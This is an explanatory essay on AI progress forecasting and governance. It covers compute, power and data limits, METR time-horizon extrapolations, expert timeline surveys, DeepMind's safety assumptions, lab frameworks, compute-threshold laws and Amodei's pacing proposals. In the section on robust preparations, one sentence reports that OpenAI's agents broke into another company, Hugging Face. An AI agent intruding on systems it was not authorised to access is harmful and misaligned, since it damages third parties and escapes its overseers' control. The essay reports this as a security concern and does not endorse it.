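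Epoch AI expected electricity to run short first, followed by chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the power needed to train a frontier model was doubling every year as of 2025, even though chips were becoming about 40% more energy-efficient each year. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports a projection that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 will need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts of power, about the output of nine large nuclear reactors.

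Bigger sites also take longer to build. A 100,000-chip cluster usually takes one to two years, according to Epoch AI, although xAI finished its Colossus cluster of that size in 122 days. Meta's planned 1.5-gigawatt site will take four or five years. A lab that wants to see what one cluster produces before it pays for the next must therefore wait longer at each step.

Money is another limit. According to Epoch AI, Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. If OpenAI tripled its spending every year until 2030, it would spend $4 trillion that year, about an eighth of today's US GDP. Cheaper chips let compute grow faster than spending, but growth at the present rate can't last long unless AI starts to bring in revenue on that scale.

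The supply of text is harder to judge. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs a model with 41 trillion parameters and 820 trillion tokens, about 55 times as many tokens as Meta used for its small Llama 3. Epoch AI thought in 2024 that data would not hold labs back, partly because models can also learn from pictures and video. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* predicts that text will plausibly be short for the compute of 2026 and probably very short for that of 2028 to 2030. It treats money as a smaller problem, predicting that a bust would at worst leave labs with a third of the compute they would otherwise have in 2031.

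### From compute to abilities

By the Chinchilla formula, 400 times the compute would cut the reducible loss by about 60%. Nobody knows how to convert that into a list of jobs a model could do, so many forecasters extrapolate abilities directly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the best-known method, METR's time horizon.

METR first times skilled people on a set of software tasks and then gives the same tasks to a model. It fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

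P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures how long the task takes a person, not how long the model works.

In early 2025 the best models had a time horizon of around 110 minutes, which had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, but Understanding AI notes that the confidence interval was 5 to 66 hours. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are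 unreliable with this task set.

Few employers would hand over a job to a system that fails half the time. Mythos Preview's horizon for 80% success was 3 hours and 6 minutes. Together with its 50% horizon, that implies a b of about 0.85, which gives a 95% horizon of half an hour and a 99% horizon of four minutes. These last two figures extrapolate the curve well past what the tests can support, but they show how much the horizon depends on the success rate a planner requires.

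A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours. The table shows when the horizon would reach that length, counting from May 2026, if it doubled every seven months, as in the original paper, or every four months, as in more recent reports.

| Horizon in May 2026 | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 55 hours (top of the interval) | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| 16 hours (central estimate) | Autumn 2028 | Mid-2030 |
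| 8.5 hours (bottom of the interval) | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
| 3.1 hours (80% success) | Mid-2029 | Autumn 2031 |

The doubling time matters more than the starting point, and it may not stay constant. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth was in this easier range. The choice of tasks adds further error, which METR (2026) says is often a factor of two in either direction.

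The horizon is also much shorter in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That puts the 50% horizon inside OpenAI at no more than about three hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes that extrapolating METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do, and that the gap is widening.

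OpenAI's figures support the first half of that better than the second. In March its agents completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed a larger share of tasks twice as long. The length of task they could do at a given success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months, consistent with METR's trend. Naam finds much slower growth from June to October in the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. Both can be right if agents' ability to attempt longer tasks is improving faster than their reliability.

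Success also varies greatly with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but 25% in writing code for the systems that serve its models. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. One was to design a new AI evaluation, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two models that lead Epoch AI's general capabilities index on Epoch AI's own work, and neither met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

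Someone planning cyber defences can use the METR trend almost unchanged, because breaking into a computer is a software task with a clear result. For human-level AI, the dates in the table are closer to the earliest plausible dates than to a central forecast.

### Choosing a date to be ready

Forecasters who rely less on scaling trends tend to give later dates. In 2021, one method that ignores how AI works and treats it as a member of a class of ambitious technologies gave an 8% chance of human-level AI by 2036. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, the combined forecast for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

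The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey asked about a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of their tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times their cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives this century, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record of predictions. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance that it arrives before 2039 and a 75% chance that it arrives before 2065. Multiplying by the 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

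These dates don't contradict METR's trend, because a system could do a year's programming long before it outperformed professionals in every office job. But the panel underestimated short-term progress. The median expert predicted that the longest 80% horizon would be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

A planner who accepts the panel's forecast should still not aim to be ready in 2050. Suppose being ready a year too early costs e, and being ready a year too late costs l. Total expected cost is lowest if the planner is ready on the date when the chance that the ability has already arrived equals

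e / (e + l)

If a year of delay is four times as bad as a year of being ready too early, preparations should be ready by the time the chance that human-level AI has arrived reaches 20%. The panel's figures imply that this is 2039, so a preparation that takes five years should start by 2034. Someone who instead put a 20% chance on human-level AI by 2030 would already be a year late in starting.

### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

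Labs rarely state the assumptions behind their safety plans, but Google DeepMind listed five in April 2025. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out a plan for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, which it describes as plausible by 2030.

| Assumption | Main argument | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The current paradigm continues | Compute, data and better algorithms have driven progress, can plausibly keep growing until 2030, and have no mature rival | Develop safety methods for systems that learn and search |
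| There is no human ceiling | AI already far surpasses people at some tasks and is becoming more general | Use AI to help supervise AI |
| Dates are uncertain | Forecasts disagree widely, and forecasters have a poor record | Prefer methods that engineers could apply quickly to current models |
| Progress may accelerate | Some economic models allow automated research to speed itself up | Let AI do more of the safety research |
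| Progress is roughly continuous | Abilities have not usually made large jumps when compute and research effort grew gradually | Test methods on each generation and leave far more powerful systems for later |

The first two together amount to the size premise, which denies a ceiling below human level, plus DeepMind's further claim that progress won't stop at human level. The evidence for that further claim is strongest in games. The best chess program had a rating of 3643 in 2024, against a human record of 2882, which would give the program an expected score of 98.8% against the strongest player in history. For AI in general, the case is that Shah and colleagues looked for a principled reason why progress should stop at human level and found none. Their failure to find one supports the claim only if such a reason would be easy to find.

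The "current paradigm" is broader than the strong version of the scaling hypothesis. It includes new algorithms as well as more compute, so the one or two breakthroughs that Hassabis expects would count as part of it, as long as the resulting systems still used learning and search.

Substrate independence isn't on the list. If it were false, progress on chips could stall, and the first assumption would fail. Shah and colleagues consider such a stall but don't discuss its cause. They think their plan would then fail gracefully, since weaker AI poses less danger. A new paradigm would be worse, because many of their methods would no longer apply while AI kept getting more powerful.

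The fourth assumption comes with an equation from economics. If A is the quality of AI software and I is the research effort that goes into it, the growth rate of A is

θ × I^λ / A^β

Here θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Some published estimates put λ above β, and others put it below.

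The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic is some direct evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that progress since October 2025 was about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes this as a strong reason to expect fully automated AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect runaway progress afterwards. More research labour has not yet run into a shortage of compute for experiments, but it still could.

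### Promises tied to abilities

The safety frameworks of all three leading labs require certain safeguards to be in place if a model develops a dangerous ability. This turns the fourth step of the plan into a rule, and the lab doesn't have to predict when a model will develop that ability.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. One sign of the "Critical" level in self-improvement is that, for several months, advances as large as the one from o1 to o3 take a fifth as long as they did in 2024.

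Anthropic used to schedule tests of its models by scale. A 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full assessment whenever effective compute had risen fourfold, which happens about every seven months at Epoch AI's estimated growth rates. Anthropic also originally committed to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, but it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. One of the policy's remaining thresholds is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, and Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

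These frameworks depend on DeepMind's assumption of continuity. A lab that tests each generation will have time to add safeguards if the next model is only somewhat more capable, but not if an ability goes from absent to dangerous between two tests. Single abilities sometimes jump suddenly, as they did in the Pythia experiments, so a sensible framework sets its trigger well below the level at which an ability becomes dangerous.

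### Why laws count FLOP

Legislators have mostly used compute to decide which models a law covers. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Their main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. GPT-4, at an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, exceeds only the European threshold, while Grok 4 exceeds both.

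A compute threshold makes sense only if something like the size premise is true, because legislators want to cover the models that could be dangerous, and compute identifies those only if bigger models are generally more capable. One advantage of using compute is that a developer knows the figure before training starts, when there is no model to test.

Better algorithms weaken the link between compute and capability. If they cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in a little over two years, and could then fall outside the American laws altogether. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are far behind the frontier. The revenue test exempts small companies with such models, but it could also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

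Inference compute weakens the link further, because the scaling laws cover only the compute used in training. According to estimates that Ord used, a model can make up for a hundredfold shortage of training compute by using 1,000 times as much inference compute. Running thousands of agents together may also add capability. The same model can therefore do much more for users who pay for more inference compute.

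Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has proposed that labs pace themselves by perplexity instead. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7, as if the model were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Perplexity would automatically reflect better algorithms, because they lower the loss too. But labs would need to agree on a text and a way of dividing it into tokens, and the measure would still miss gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

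Congress has considered other criteria. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, a bill that would require audits based on a company's revenue and resources. The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk". At the state level, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law.

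### Amodei's speed limits

Amodei has believed in scaling for longer than almost anyone, yet he doesn't want the law to cap compute. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation for frontier developers with five elements:

1. Developers would assess a model's risks when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as when they release it.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
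3. Outside evaluators would work inside each lab with access like an employee's.
4. A much more capable model could not help to build the next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work.
5. Regulators would block models that passed certain levels of ability without a matching improvement in safety.

The fifth element is Amodei's alternative to a compute cap. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a qualified agency would set the levels, and he proposes no figures. Such a rule would keep working as algorithms improved. But it depends on tests that can detect the ability in question, and METR finds that research ability is getting harder to measure.

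The waiting period would slow progress less than it may appear to, because a lab could keep using its previous model for research and would lose only the extra speed the new one offered. That loss would be substantial if the new model doubled the pace of research, but barely noticeable if it increased the pace by a tenth.

Access is already a problem for evaluators. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic let METR investigate how much AI was speeding up its research, but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions.

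OpenAI's federal proposal is weaker than Anthropic's on the central point. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a release, whereas under Anthropic's proposal the government could. Others want much stricter limits than either company proposes. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states might build such AI first, its benefits are great, and it can be built safely.

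### One plan for three futures

A planner can prepare for human-level AI without deciding whether the scaling hypothesis is true. Suppose a planner gives a 40% chance that scaling present methods is enough for human-level AI, a 35% chance that it takes one more major idea, and a 25% chance that progress stalls for decades. The next table gives invented values for the benefits of five preparations in each of these futures. Each preparation takes one unit of resources, so it is worthwhile in a given future if its benefit there is more than 1.

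| Preparation | Scaling suffices (40%) | One new idea (35%) | Stall (25%) | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing models, and the computers that agents could attack | 10 | 8 | 3 | 7.6 |
| Outside testers with access to unreleased models | 8 | 6 | 2 | 5.8 |
| Income support that expands automatically if office jobs disappear | 6 | 5 | 2 | 4.7 |
| Safety methods that suit only today's kind of model | 8 | 0 | 2 | 3.7 |
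| Power stations that only a far larger training run would need | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.6 |

The first three measures are useful however AI develops. Security is valuable even if models never improve, because OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company, Hugging Face. Income support that starts only when unemployment rises costs little until then, and it would also help in recessions that AI didn't cause.

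The fourth row is a good bet, but it would be useless against a new kind of system, which is why DeepMind says it would have to rethink its plans if one appeared. The power stations are a poor bet unless scaling works.

Now suppose the planner is a sceptic who gives scaling a 10% chance and the other two futures 45% each. The expected benefits become 6.0, 4.4, 3.8, 1.7 and 0.8. Only the power stations stop being worth their cost, so the sceptic would buy almost the same things as the believer, though they would disagree about how much to spend.

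The middle future, which depends on a new idea, deserves more attention than it usually gets. Nobody can predict from trends when that idea will come, and when it does, labs will already own the chips to use it at full scale. Abilities could then improve abruptly, with little of the warning that DeepMind expects because it assumes continuous progress. This is a reason to prepare in advance rather than wait for a trend to reach some level.

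### Could the plan bring it about?

Planning on the hypothesis could help to make it true. If governments and companies expect scaling to work, they build data centres, train engineers in the current methods and neglect the alternatives. DeepMind uses this reasoning to support its first assumption, arguing that the paradigm will probably continue because so much money and expertise already depend on it. A better approach might then go unexplored, and human-level AI might arrive before anyone can handle it.

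The objection is right about the date but not about the hypothesis. If scaling has a limit, more spending can't remove it. And as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, investors have more reason to look for something cheaper as scaling gets more expensive, as the backers of Sutskever and LeCun have done.

It also matters who is planning, because a lab that plans to stay in front adds chips, unlike a ministry that drafts an emergency plan. Amodei admits that being ahead "accelerates the field", but he argues that a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practices, for instance because job candidates ask about them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that this starts two races, one towards safety and one towards superintelligence, and that he finds even the winner's safety inadequate. Anthropic has since delayed pretraining its next model by at least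 six weeks. At Epoch AI's growth rates, effective compute grows by about a third in six weeks, so the delay is a real setback for Anthropic but a small one in the race.

Another objection is that plans for human-level AI draw attention away from harm that AI already causes, such as fraud, unfair decisions about loans or jobs, and dangerous advice to vulnerable people. The two efforts often need the same things, including independent testing, incident reports and clear liability, so progress on one can help the other. But regulators have a limited number of experts, and time they spend on hypothetical systems leaves less for faulty ones already in use. A regulator who wants to put present harms first can rank preparations by the stall column, since those benefits don't depend on AI improving.
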